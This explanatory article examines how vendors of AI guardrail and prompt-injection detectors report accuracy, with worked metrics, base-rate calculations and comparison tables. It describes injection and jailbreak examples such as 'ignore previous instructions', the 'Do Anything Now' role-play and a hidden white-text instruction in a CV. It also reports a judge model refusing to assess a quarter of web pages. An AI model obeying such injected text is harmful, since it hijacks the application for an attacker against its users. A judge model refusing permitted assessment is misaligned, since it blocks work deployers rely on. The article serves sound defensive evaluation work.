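# Accuracy claims of commercial AI guardrail and prompt-injection detection products

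## What guardrail products do and how their errors are counted

Companies build large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, into chatbots, search tools and agents that act on a user's behalf. A guardrail is a filter outside the model that screens its inputs, its outputs or the data its tools return while the application runs. It looks for text that hijacks the model and for content that the organisation running the application (the deployer) does not want to receive or publish. Vendors often advertise guardrails with a single percentage, such as "98% detection". The meaning of that percentage depends on what the filter was looking for and which of its mistakes the vendor counted.

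Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory last updated on 20 November 2026, lists seventeen such products. Check Point AI Guardrails, as Check Point (2026) now calls it, was long sold as Lakera Guard. F5 AI Guardrails was formerly CalypsoAI, from the company of that name that F5 (2025) bought. Microsoft offers Azure Prompt Shields, Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, and Google Cloud offers Model Armor. Meta gives away Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small detectors that deployers can run on their own hardware. Protect AI's LLM Guard, a free toolkit, no longer has active maintainers. Its last release dates from May 2025, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. Its code repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, although the software still installs.

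### The path of a request

When an employee asks a company's email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, the application joins the request to the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and sends both to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to fetch the messages. The mail system returns them as tool output, which the application passes to the model, and the model writes the summary. The model has now received the developer's instructions, the employee's request and any emails from strangers in one stream of text. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, attribute part of the security problem to this mixing, because the model has no adequate way to tell whose text carries authority.

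A guardrail can sit at several places along this path. Microsoft offers four: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool positions exist only for agents and are still in preview. In the basic arrangement described in Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Model Armor checks the prompt before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* recommends checking after the model answers but before anyone sees the answer, with an optional earlier check on the input. For agents, it recommends a check at every step. If an application uses a fixed set of documents, Check Point advises screening each document once, when the deployer adds it, to reduce later delays and costs.

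Detection also depends heavily on how the deployer passes text to the guardrail. A developer's instruction ("You are a banking assistant") closely resembles an attack ("You are a chemistry expert"), so AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* tells deployers to put tags around the user's input. If an application calls a model directly through Bedrock and omits the tags, the prompt-attack filter detects nothing. Model Armor examines each prompt and each answer separately, with no memory of the conversation, and does not decode text in formats such as Base64. In Microsoft's system, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail, so tool responses go unscreened if the agent's guardrail has no control for them. A detection rate measured on a correctly configured product does not apply to a deployer who has missed one of these settings.

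When a detector flags something, the mildest response is to log it and let it through. Google Cloud calls this "inspect only", Check Point "Detect mode" and AWS "Detect (no action)". The usual alternative is to block the request or the answer, and some products can also remove or mask the offending passage. MintMCP's *Best Prompt Injection Detection Tools (2026)* (2026), a vendor's own buying guide, lists an "ask" action among its rules, alongside flagging, blocking and masking. An action of that kind lets a person decide whether an agent continues. Often the product only returns a verdict and the deployer's application must do the blocking, so an attack can count as detected and still reach the model. Microsoft therefore reports "detected" and "filtered" as separate values for each request.

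### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and harmful content

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) defines it in terms of an application that has an instruction *X* and data *d* for a task *t*. The attacker alters *d* so that the application performs a different task *t′*. In a direct injection, the user types the text. AWS gives the example of a bank customer who tells the bank's assistant to forget everything earlier, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. In an indirect injection, the text is in content that the model reads. Palit and Woods describe a job applicant who hides an instruction to select this candidate in white type on a white page. The recruiter can't see it, but the screening software reads it with the rest of the CV. The victim in this case is the application's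 user, who may never learn that an attack took place.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In a well-known family of jailbreaks, "Do Anything Now", the user tells the model to play an AI that has no rules. Harmful-content filters check for subject matter, whatever method the prompt uses. Microsoft's content categories are hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, with a separate strength setting for each. Google Cloud's categories include harassment and dangerous content, and deployers cannot switch off its filter for child sexual abuse material.

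These categories overlap only in part, which is one reason a product can be good at one and poor at another. The pizza request is a harmless injection, while a blunt question about how to buy a gun illegally is harmful but doesn't try to manipulate the model. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, the detector flags explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful or would work. By that definition, Prompt Guard 2 is right to pass the gun question, but a test that listed the question as an attack would record a miss. Check Point's *Prompt Defense* does not count "Give me the secret" as an attack, because it is harmful only if the deployer has given the model a secret to keep. AWS has a category for attempts to extract the system prompt but covers it in only one of its two service tiers.

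Indirect injection is also hard to detect because an attack can look like an ordinary instruction. Microsoft's example of an attack hidden in a document is a sentence asking for a company blog post that announces a security breach. It has no telltale phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", and it would be a normal request in an email from a head of communications. Web pages, too, are full of legitimate instructions, including button labels, navigation and help text (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *BrowseSafe++*, 2026). A detector that has learned the phrases users type in attacks will miss the blog-post sentence, while one that reacts to any command will flag harmless pages, which researchers call over-defence. The user's original request would settle whether an instruction is an attack, but most detectors never receive it. Only one of the fifteen detectors that *Passing the Test You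 Trained On* (2026) evaluated could take the request as an input.

### Detector types and thresholds

The detector is the part of a guardrail that reaches the verdict. The simplest detectors are lists of words and patterns, which cost almost nothing to run but match only what somebody has already written down. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), a set of 75 patterns ran in under a millisecond and was almost always right when it flagged something, but it caught only 14% of the attacks. Small fine-tuned classifiers are compact language models trained on labelled examples to output a score instead of prose. Meta's two versions have 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and take about 19 and 92 milliseconds for a passage of 512 tokens, or word fragments, on a data-centre chip. The most expensive type is a general-purpose language model used as a judge,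 with written instructions to decide whether a text is an attack. Le and colleagues measured 1.4 to 5.9 seconds per prompt for their judges, against 0.04 seconds for two small classifiers on a laptop chip and 0.63 seconds for Amazon's filter. In *CAITLYN* (2026), a basic judge took roughly four to five seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent per text. Whole web pages cost more. Chen and colleagues paid between $18.95 and $180.61 per 1,000 pages to use leading commercial models as detectors, and about $0.18 to run a small detector they had trained themselves.

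Deployers accept the delay because a judge can weigh context. Le and colleagues instruct theirs to remove fictional or academic framing, classify the request that remains, argue against its draft verdict and then decide. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, runs one version in front of public-service chatbots. A judge can also read the user's request alongside the tool output, which addresses the blog-post problem. But a judge is less predictable than a classifier. Le and colleagues warn that the same prompt can get different verdicts on different runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

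Detectors of all types usually produce a score, or something that can serve as one, and flag any text that scores above a threshold. In the example on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a prompt that begins "Ignore your previous instructions" scores 1.000. Le and colleagues convert their judge's verbal verdicts into scores, with "attack, high confidence" becoming 1.0, "attack, low confidence" 0.6, "safe, low confidence" 0.4, and so on down to zero. A threshold of 0.5 flags every "attack" verdict. Raising it to 0.7 would exclude the low-confidence ones, which would mean fewer false alarms and more missed attacks.

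Most commercial products show named levels instead of a numeric threshold, and the same name can mean opposite policies in different products. "High" in Model Armor means that the filter flags only near-certain violations, so it flags the least. "High" in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails means the strongest filtering. Microsoft's levels for harmful content measure how severe the content is rather than how confident the detector is. Its "High" setting flags only the most severe material, yet Microsoft's own table labels that setting "most restrictive".

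### Four outcomes and the figures drawn from them

Each decision has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the input was an attack and whether the detector flagged it. The counts below are invented and describe 10,000 inputs, of which 200 are attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Harmless | 196 (false positives) | 9,604 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
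| Total | 376 | 9,624 | 10,000 |

The common metrics all come from these cells:

- Detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 180 / 200 = 90%.
- False-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags: 196 / 9,800 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks: 180 / 376 = 47.9%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (180 + 9,604) / 10,000 = 97.8%.
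- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, 2 × (0.479 × 0.9) / (0.479 + 0.9) = 0.625. The harmonic mean stays low if either of the two is low.

A vendor could truthfully describe this detector as 98% accurate, even though more than half of its alerts were false. Accuracy is the least informative of the five measures here because most inputs are harmless. A detector that never flagged anything would score 98.0%, slightly higher than the one in the table. F1 avoids this problem by excluding the 9,604 harmless inputs that passed correctly, but it combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, and a deployer may care far more about one kind of error than the other.

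Detection rate and false-positive rate should be reported together, because a product can detect every attack by flagging everything or avoid all false positives by flagging nothing. The pair of rates at a given threshold is called the operating point. Researchers also report AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Because AUC covers every threshold, a deployer cannot use a high AUC to predict how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use.

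Error rates also depend on what the tester counts as one input. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises deployers to split longer texts and scan the pieces separately. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, its errors are independent, and one flagged piece is enough to flag the whole document, the false-positive rate for ten-piece documents is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The choice of input also matters when a detector scans an answer as it is being generated. Check Point gives the example of a sentence that triggers the detector at "I like to kill" but turns out to be harmless when it continues "time by playing video games". Whether that is a false positive depends on whether the tester scores the fragment or the finished sentence.

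Error rates also depend on how missing verdicts are counted. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to judge web pages, and it refused to answer on at least a quarter of them. On HTML pages, its false-positive rate was 6.5% excluding refusals and 23.6% when each refusal was counted as a flag. The higher figure applies to deployers whose applications block any page the judge refuses to assess.

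## What vendors publish about accuracy

Vendors seldom publish the four counts behind their figures. A product page usually has one or two percentages, and some have none. Lakera's page for Lakera Guard, *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, lists a score of 97.7% on a benchmark called PINT, a false-positive rate of 0.16% and a response time of under 17 milliseconds. Lakera gives no threshold for the two accuracy figures and does not identify the harmless texts it used to measure the false-positive rate. The page is undated, but its list of supported models includes Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024, so at least part of the text is old.

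Mozilla.ai's developer documentation for *Lakera Guard* lists five confidence levels for the product's verdicts, from "confident" to "unlikely". Lakera does not say which of these levels it counted as detections, and its figures depend on that threshold.

Check Point (2025) published different numbers when it announced in September 2025 that it was buying Lakera: detection above 98%, false positives below 0.5% and a delay of under 50 milliseconds. It did not name a test set or a threshold. The limits on false positives and delay are consistent with the product page, but the earlier PINT score of 97.7% is below 98%. The newer figure may come from another version or test, or it may use another metric, since a PINT score is not necessarily a detection rate. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* presents the same numbers as what the product "has been shown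 to deliver", but Check Point's press release does not describe a test that showed this.

### A private test set owned by a contestant

PINT stands for Prompt Injection Test. When it announced the first version, Lakera described 3,007 English inputs in five categories:

- attacks from public prompt-injection datasets;
- attacks from Lakera's own database, some of them from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password;
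- "hard negatives", which are harmless inputs containing words or patterns common in attacks;
- genuine messages from users to chatbots;
- public documents from the internet.

Lakera says the mix of harmless and malicious inputs closely matches what it sees in practice. It does not give the proportion or number of inputs in each category.

A tester scores a detector by running every input through it and comparing the verdicts with Lakera's labels. Lakera has released the code for this, but its announcement does not include the formula that turns the comparisons into a score, and the detection rate implied by 97.7% depends on that formula. The following calculations assume that the 0.16% false-positive rate also comes from PINT. If the score is balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless inputs that pass, the detection rate is 2 × 97.7 − 99.84, or 95.6%,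 and the product misses about one attack in 23. If the score is plain accuracy and a quarter of the inputs are attacks, the detection rate is (97.7 − 0.75 × 99.84) / 0.25, or 91.3%. If a tenth of the inputs are attacks, it falls to 78.4%, and the product misses more than one attack in five.

Lakera says the benchmark aims to measure how well a product detects true positives and minimises false negatives. These are the same ability, because each missed attack lowers the detection rate. The benchmark's hard negatives test for false positives, but Lakera doesn't explain how much they count towards the score.

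The set is also too small to measure rare errors precisely. Even if all 3,007 inputs were harmless, a rate of 0.16% would amount to about five false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.05% to 0.4%. The estimate could be much more precise if Lakera measured it on a larger set, but Lakera does not mention one on the product page.

Lakera keeps the PINT inputs private to prevent overfitting, in which a detector learns the particular examples in a test and scores better on them than on new attacks. This is a good reason, because public attack collections soon become training data. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, for example, lists open datasets of injections and jailbreaks among the detector's training data. A vendor that cannot see the PINT inputs cannot train on them or adjust its threshold to suit them. Lakera also invites other vendors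 to submit products for scoring and lets researchers request access.

The drawback of PINT is that Lakera holds the data and also competes on the benchmark. Outsiders cannot inspect the labels, and vendors disagree about what counts as an attack. Gandalf's players ask a model for a secret, yet Check Point's current documentation for Lakera's product does not treat "Give me the secret" as an attack. If PINT contains such prompts, Lakera decided how to label them, and a rival that defines attacks differently loses points without being able to see why.

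Lakera promises that its product "is not - and will never be - directly trained" on any PINT input. That rules out memorising the test, but Lakera could still train on thousands of other prompts from the same game and the same database, and it says on its product page that the detector draws on both. It could also choose between two versions of the detector by comparing their PINT scores. Both are ordinary engineering practice and there is no evidence of anything worse, but either would make PINT an easier test for Lakera than for its rivals.

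PINT is also only partly secret. One category comes from public datasets, and some of the Gandalf prompts come from a collection that Lakera released. Lakera says that "no model" is directly trained on the set, but it can vouch only for its own training data, not for that of other companies' detectors. PINT is probably more useful for ranking Lakera's rivals against one another than for comparing Lakera with them.

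### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Meta's test data are private too, but its headline figure is easier to interpret because it comes with a false-positive rate. On a benchmark built from datasets that Meta did not use in training, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of English jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless inputs. The smaller model caught 88.7% at the same false-positive rate.

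The results for the first Prompt Guard show why the pairing matters. Its AUC on the benchmark was 0.987, close to the larger new model's 0.998, but it caught only 21.2% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Meta credits the improvement to a training change that makes the model reliably give its highest scores to text resembling known attacks, even among unfamiliar inputs. For languages other than English, Meta publishes only the AUC (0.995 for the larger model and 0.942 for the smaller), so a deployer with French or Hindi users has no published detection rate to consult.

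Meta does not publish the threshold either. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents*, Meta tuned it until the false-positive rate reached 1%. The sample code on the model card picks whichever label scores higher, "benign" or "malicious", which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. Unless Meta's threshold is also 0.5, a developer who copies the code will run the detector at a threshold for which Meta has published no rates.

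Meta's second test used AgentDojo, an environment in which AI agents carry out tasks while some of the data they read contains injected instructions. Meta measured the share of attacks that each detector prevented when its interventions reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model prevented 81.2% and the smaller one 78.4%. The larger model's 97.5% in the first test and its 81.2% here aren't directly comparable, because they measure different things. The AgentDojo figure is more relevant for someone building an email agent.

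*Cybersecurity for Agents* also reports that attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall, Meta's package of protections, and 1.7% of the time with it. A vendor could truthfully advertise the second result as "98.3% of attacks stopped", but 82.4% failed even without a guardrail. A figure for the whole system includes the protected model's own resistance, so a deployer with a weaker model should not expect the same result.

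### Claims without a rate

The three large cloud companies publish less than Meta does. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on Azure AI Content Safety defines true and false positives and negatives for its harmful-content filters but gives no rates, on the grounds that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy". Performance does depend on the customer's use and data, as Microsoft explains, but Microsoft could still publish results on several named datasets.

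Microsoft asks deployers to measure the error rates themselves and suggests starting with 50 examples per category. That is enough to expose a badly chosen setting but too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A detector that flagged none of 50 harmless texts could still have a true false-positive rate of almost 6%. Microsoft says that an understanding of context "leads to fewer false positives" in Prompt Shields, its detector of prompt attacks, but it gives no figure and doesn't say what it is comparing Prompt Shields with.

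Amazon publishes a figure of 88% for its harmful-content filters but describes it in two ways. On the product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS says the filters help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, which is a detection rate. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, AWS says the product detects such material "with up to 88% accuracy". A filter with 88% accuracy could have a lower detection rate. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless items, it could reach that accuracy by catching 80% of the harmful items and wrongly flagging 4% of the harmless ones. Both descriptions say "up to", so 88% is a best case. The product page also gives a figure of 99%, but for a separate feature that checks whether a model's answers are factually correct.

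For prompt attacks, AWS publishes the improvement between the two tiers of Bedrock Guardrails, Classic and Standard, but not the actual rates for either. *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an AWS blog post from June 2025, reports that the newer Standard tier has a 30% improvement in detection rate, a 16% gain in balanced accuracy, and a lower false-positive rate than Classic. If Classic caught half the attacks, Standard would catch 65% if AWS means a relative increase, or 80% if it means percentage points. If both figures are percentage points, they imply that the false-positive rate fell by about two points. AWS left existing guardrails on Classic by default, so customers who haven't switched don't get the improvement. AWS's reference documentation, *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, describes the gain only as protection against prompt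 attacks that performs "more consistently and reliably".

In the same blog post, AWS reports a detection rate of over 78% for harmful content and balanced accuracy of over 88% across 14 common languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless inputs that pass. If both figures are close to their stated minimums, about 98% of harmless inputs passed, so the false-positive rate is roughly 2%. AWS did not publish that rate, but the post includes a short script that deployers can use to calculate it on their own data.

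Google's overview of Model Armor gives no percentages for false positives. It describes the risk as "very low" at the High setting, "moderate" at Medium and above, and "high" at Low and above. Google suggests starting with the medium setting for prompt injection and jailbreaks, and with the High setting, which flags the least, for applications such as its own Gemini Enterprise. It also advises deployers to run known safe queries and measure the false-positive rate on typical traffic. The descriptions rank the settings, but a deployer cannot use them to compare Model Armor with a product that advertises a 1% false-positive rate.

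### Vendors that test their rivals

Smaller competitors have measured accuracy rates that the large companies do not publish. NeuralTrust, which sells its own detectors, reports that its jailbreak detector caught 92% of attacks with 2.3% false positives on a test of 21,600 prompts in nine languages. For indirect injection, it reports 99.8% detection with 0.6% false positives, and no false positives on what it calls realistic harmless agent traffic. On jailbreaks, it claims to lead Amazon's filter by 18 percentage points and Microsoft's Prompt Shields by 59 "at matched false-positive rates".

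Matching the false-positive rates makes the comparison fairer. But Prompt Shields returns a yes-or-no verdict, so NeuralTrust presumably adjusted its own threshold to match Microsoft's rate. The 59-point lead would then apply at that rate, which may be far from the 2.3% that goes with the 92%.

Alice, another guardrail vendor, published a fuller comparison in August 2025. It ran six detectors, its own among them, on more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages. The harmless prompts included ordinary questions and "triggering" ones, such as a student's question about how a denial-of-service attack works. The attacks included disguised instructions and prompts meant to produce harmful output such as hate speech. Johnston (2025), in *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary*, gives these results:

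| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 82.6% | 5.4% | 0.890 | 0.857 |
| ProtectAI | 72.3% | 27.5% | 0.580 | 0.643 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 51.1% | 7.0% | 0.793 | 0.621 |
| Bedrock (Amazon) | 46.3% | 9.8% | 0.712 | 0.561 |
| Deepset | 95.5% | 77.0% | 0.395 | 0.558 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 27.3% | 2.8% | 0.838 | 0.412 |

Alice published precision, detection rate and false-positive rate, which together let a reader calculate the share of attacks in the test set. That share is between 34% and 35% in all six rows of the table, which is consistent with Alice having run every product on the same set of prompts.

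Alice chose those prompts and sorted them using attack categories from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Using outside categories limits a vendor's freedom somewhat, but Alice still decided which examples to put in each category and how to label them. Its choices probably lowered the score of Meta's detector, Prompt Guard 2, which isn't designed to catch a prompt that asks for hate speech without trying to override earlier instructions. This may explain part of the difference between the 97.5% at 1% false positives in Meta's own test and the 51.1% at 7.0% in Alice's. The two results don't contradict each other, since the prompts and probably the thresholds were different, but a deployer who had read only Meta's model card would expect much better performance than Alice measured.

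Johnston's summary does not state which settings Alice used for its rivals' products. Amazon's F1 score was 0.382 in French, 0.229 in Dutch and 0.011 in Chinese. The near-zero Chinese score suggests that Alice tested the Classic tier of Bedrock Guardrails, which supports only English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier, which AWS had introduced two months earlier, covers more than 60 languages. If Alice did test Classic, the result is accurate for customers who had kept the default but is weak evidence of how well the product can perform. The summary also doesn't specify which size of Prompt Guard 2 Alice ran, and the language table labels it "Llama Guard 2", which is the name of a different Meta product.

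The choice of headline metrics also favours Alice, but only against some competitors. Johnston leads with precision and F1, where Alice ranked first, and calls Alice's false-positive rate "low". Microsoft's rate was about half as high, and Deepset caught more attacks. Alice beat the Amazon, Meta and ProtectAI detectors on both error rates, so no choice of metric would put any of those three ahead of it on this data. Its advantage over Microsoft is less clear, because it caught three times as many attacks but raised nearly twice as many false alarms, and some deployers would prefer Microsoft's detector.

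F1 makes the Microsoft result look worse than it is. A useless filter that flagged every prompt in Alice's test would score about 0.51, well above Microsoft's 0.412. Deepset's detector also outranks Microsoft's, even though it flagged 77% of the harmless prompts. Johnston also reports F0.5, a combined score that gives precision more weight than detection. On F0.5, Microsoft ranks above Deepset, Prompt Guard 2 rises from third to second, and Alice stays first.

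Other vendors' comparisons also favor their own products. GuardionAI's leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, ranks GuardionAI's own product first. In Meta's AgentDojo test, both of its new detectors far outperformed three rivals, which prevented between 12.9% and 22.2% of attacks. This can happen without bad faith, because a vendor builds a detector for the attacks it knows about and then writes a test with the same attacks in mind. It can also leave comparisons it loses unpublished. Results that go against the vendor's interest deserve more trust, such as Alice's finding that Microsoft's filter raised fewer false alarms than Alice's own.

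### What a claim must state before it can be checked

The table below lists the claims together. An empty cell means that the vendor does not give the item alongside the figure.

| Vendor and product | Figure | Metric | Test set | Threshold | False-positive rate | Date | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera, Lakera Guard | 97.7% | PINT score | PINT: 3,007 English inputs, private | | 0.16%, test set not named | | Lakera |
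| Check Point, Lakera platform | Above 98% | Detection rate | | | Below 0.5% | September 2025 | |
| Meta, Prompt Guard 2 86M | 97.5% | Detection rate | Private English jailbreak set | Tuned to 1% false positives, value not given | 1% | | Meta |
| Meta, Prompt Guard 2 22M | 88.7% | Detection rate | Same set | Same method | 1% | | Meta |
| Meta, Prompt Guard 2 86M | 81.2% | Attacks prevented | AgentDojo | Tuned to a 3% loss of usefulness | | | Meta |
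| Microsoft, harmful-content filters | | | | | | | |
| AWS, harmful-content filters | Up to 88% | Share blocked, elsewhere "accuracy" | | | | | |
| AWS, prompt-attack filter, Standard tier | 30% better than Classic | Detection rate | | | "Lower" than Classic | June 2025 | AWS |
| Google Cloud, Model Armor | | | | Three named levels | "Very low", "moderate" or "high" | | |
| NeuralTrust, jailbreak detector | 92% | Detection rate | 21,600 prompts, nine languages | | 2.3% | | NeuralTrust |
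| NeuralTrust, indirect-injection detector | 99.8% | Detection rate | | | 0.6% | | NeuralTrust |
| Johnston, Alice's detector | 0.857 | F1 | Over 28,000 prompts, 13 languages | | 5.4% | August 2025 | Alice |

To check any of these figures, an outsider would need to know the metric and its formula, the product version, its settings and the threshold. They would also need to know where the test inputs came from, how many there were, what share were attacks and what rule was used to label them. The false-positive rate has to come from the same run as the detection rate, because a vendor could otherwise pair the detection rate from a strict setting with the false-positive rate from a lenient one. The test date also matters, since vendors update hosted products and attackers change their methods.

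No claim in the table meets all of these conditions, and none includes a numeric threshold. Meta's figures for the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, NeuralTrust's jailbreak figures and Alice's figures come closest, because each set includes a detection rate, a false-positive rate and some description of the test data. Lakera names its benchmark but not the source of its false-positive rate. Check Point gives two limits without describing a test that supports them, and AWS gives no baseline for its 30% figure.

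Outsiders cannot repeat Meta's original test, but Meta's claim has the further advantage that they can download the detector and run exactly the same version on their own data. Mozilla.ai has done so and reports on its *Prompt Guard* page that the detector caught 97.3% of a set of Gandalf prompts and wrongly flagged 3.2% of NotInject, a collection of harmless texts containing words common in attacks. On a third dataset, from the software company deepset, its F1 was only 0.24. Each entry on that page lists the dataset, metric, threshold policy and testing software, and has a column for whether the detector had trained on the test data, but the dataset versions are "unspecified". Developers can also send their own prompts to Lakera's hosted service, which has a free tier of 10,000 requests a month. Mozilla.ai's page for *Lakera Guard* has no benchmark results yet.

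## How thresholds and the share of attacks change the figures

Changing the threshold can alter a detection rate more than changing the product. In July 2026 NeuralTrust ran Amazon's filter on its 21,600 jailbreak and harmless prompts and counted detections at each confidence level the filter reports. The filter caught 44.8% of the attacks when only high-confidence verdicts counted, 67.0% when medium-confidence verdicts were included, and 74.1% when low-confidence ones were added. On a set of toxic texts, Microsoft's harmful-content filter caught 84.0% at its most sensitive level, 26.9% at the middle level and 3.6% at the least sensitive. Microsoft's levels measure severity, so the least sensitive setting is meant to let milder insults through. Even so, Microsoft or a competitor could quote any of the three figures as the product's detection rate.

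### The curve behind a detection rate

A tester can run a detector once, save the score of every text and try out thresholds afterwards. The detection rate and the false-positive rate both rise from 0% at the highest thresholds, where the detector flags nothing, to 100% at the lowest, where it flags everything. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate gives the ROC curve, and AUC is the area under it. A detector that flagged texts at random would produce a diagonal line, because it would flag the same share of attacks as of harmless texts. A useful detector's curve rises steeply at the start, where false positives are still rare.

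*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Meta's first Prompt Guard at three thresholds. At the default of 0.5, the detector caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. At 0.999, the rates were 17.0% and 1.8%. Reducing false positives to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, at which the detector caught 12.8% of attacks.

A detection rate can't show how good a detector is without a false-positive rate, because any detector reaches 100% detection if its threshold is low enough to flag everything. In *From Detection to Decision*, a study from eBay, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 as a judge and chose its threshold mainly to avoid missed attacks. On the texts they used for tuning, the judge missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts. In their main test, on 47,611 other texts, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged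 6.8% of the attacks and 10.0% of the harmless texts at a threshold of 0.5, which is worse than flagging at random. Most of the attacks were indirect injections, and the harmless texts included prompts that resemble attacks.

The curves of two detectors can also cross, so that each is better at some false-positive rates. In the eBay test, the judge had a higher AUC (0.897) than Jev (0.871), a commercial model that returns probabilities. But at a 1% false-positive rate, Jev caught 12.5% of the attacks and the judge caught 8.4%.

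The same threshold can mean different things in different detectors, and even in two training runs of the same detector. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector five times from different random starting points and picked the threshold with the best F1 each time. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, probably because the detector gives most texts a score close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold through the middle changes few verdicts.

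Some harmless prompts score as high as real attacks, which limits what a deployer can achieve by adjusting the threshold. In one of Shire and Kim's runs, 32.1% of a set of harmless prompts about security and related topics scored 0.9 or more. None of the detectors they trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of such prompts from public collections.

### What the share of attacks does to precision

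Detection rate and false-positive rate do not change when a tester adds more harmless texts of the same kind, because each describes only one of the two groups. Precision, accuracy and F1 combine the groups, so they depend on the mix. Suppose a detector sees N inputs and a share b of them, the base rate, are attacks. It correctly flags b·N·TPR attacks, where TPR is the detection rate, and wrongly flags (1 − b)·N·FPR harmless inputs, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags removes N:

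precision = b·TPR / (b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR)

Half of the prompts in NeuralTrust's jailbreak test were attacks (b = 0.5). At that share, its detection rate of 92.0% and false-positive rate of 2.3% give a precision of 97.6%, the figure NeuralTrust publishes. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the same rates give a precision of 3.8%, or about 25 false alarms for every real attack detected.

The rate of one in 1,000 is illustrative, and deployers rarely know their true base rate. The problem long predates language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits systems that watch computers for break-ins. An earlier version, Axelsson (1999), estimated that this rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 before a substantial share of alarms were real. The requirement is less strict if one input in 1,000 is an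 attack, but a detector that catches 90% of attacks would still need a false-positive rate of 0.09% for half of its alerts to be real. That is less than a tenth of the 1% rate at which Meta reports its results.

The share of attacks can also inflate measures that cover all thresholds, such as the area under the curve that plots precision against detection rate. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored 0.920 out of 1 on this measure in the eBay test. But 88.2% of the texts were attacks, so a detector that ranked texts at random would have scored about 0.882. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model caught 1.2% of the attacks. Lan and colleagues themselves attribute the high values partly to the share of attacks.

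### GuardionAI's leaderboard

GuardionAI ranks four products by F1 on its leaderboard, with its own detector, ModernGuard, in first place. It calls its benchmarks "independent" on its overview page, *Agent Security Benchmark*. It switched on only the filters for prompt attacks and set every product to "medium to medium-high" sensitivity. The attacks included single prompts, conversations that escalate gradually and automatically refined prompts. GuardionAI does not give the number of prompts or the source of the harmless ones.

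The first two columns of figures below come from the leaderboard. The other three apply those rates to one million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks.

| Product | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% | 846 | about 163,000 | 0.5% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 27.9% | 2.4% | 279 | about 24,000 | 1.2% |
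| Google Cloud Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 107 | about 47,000 | 0.2% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 57 | about 3,000 | 1.9% |

GuardionAI reports far higher precision, from 76.4% for Google's product to 96.3% for Amazon's. Solving the formula for b shows why: between 55% and 59% of its test inputs were attacks. F1 rises with precision, so it depends on the mix too. This is how the F1 scores change if the two error rates stay the same and attacks become rarer:

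| Product | F1 in GuardionAI's test | F1 if 1% are attacks | F1 if 0.1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 86.3% | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 43.0% | 15.3% | 2.2% |
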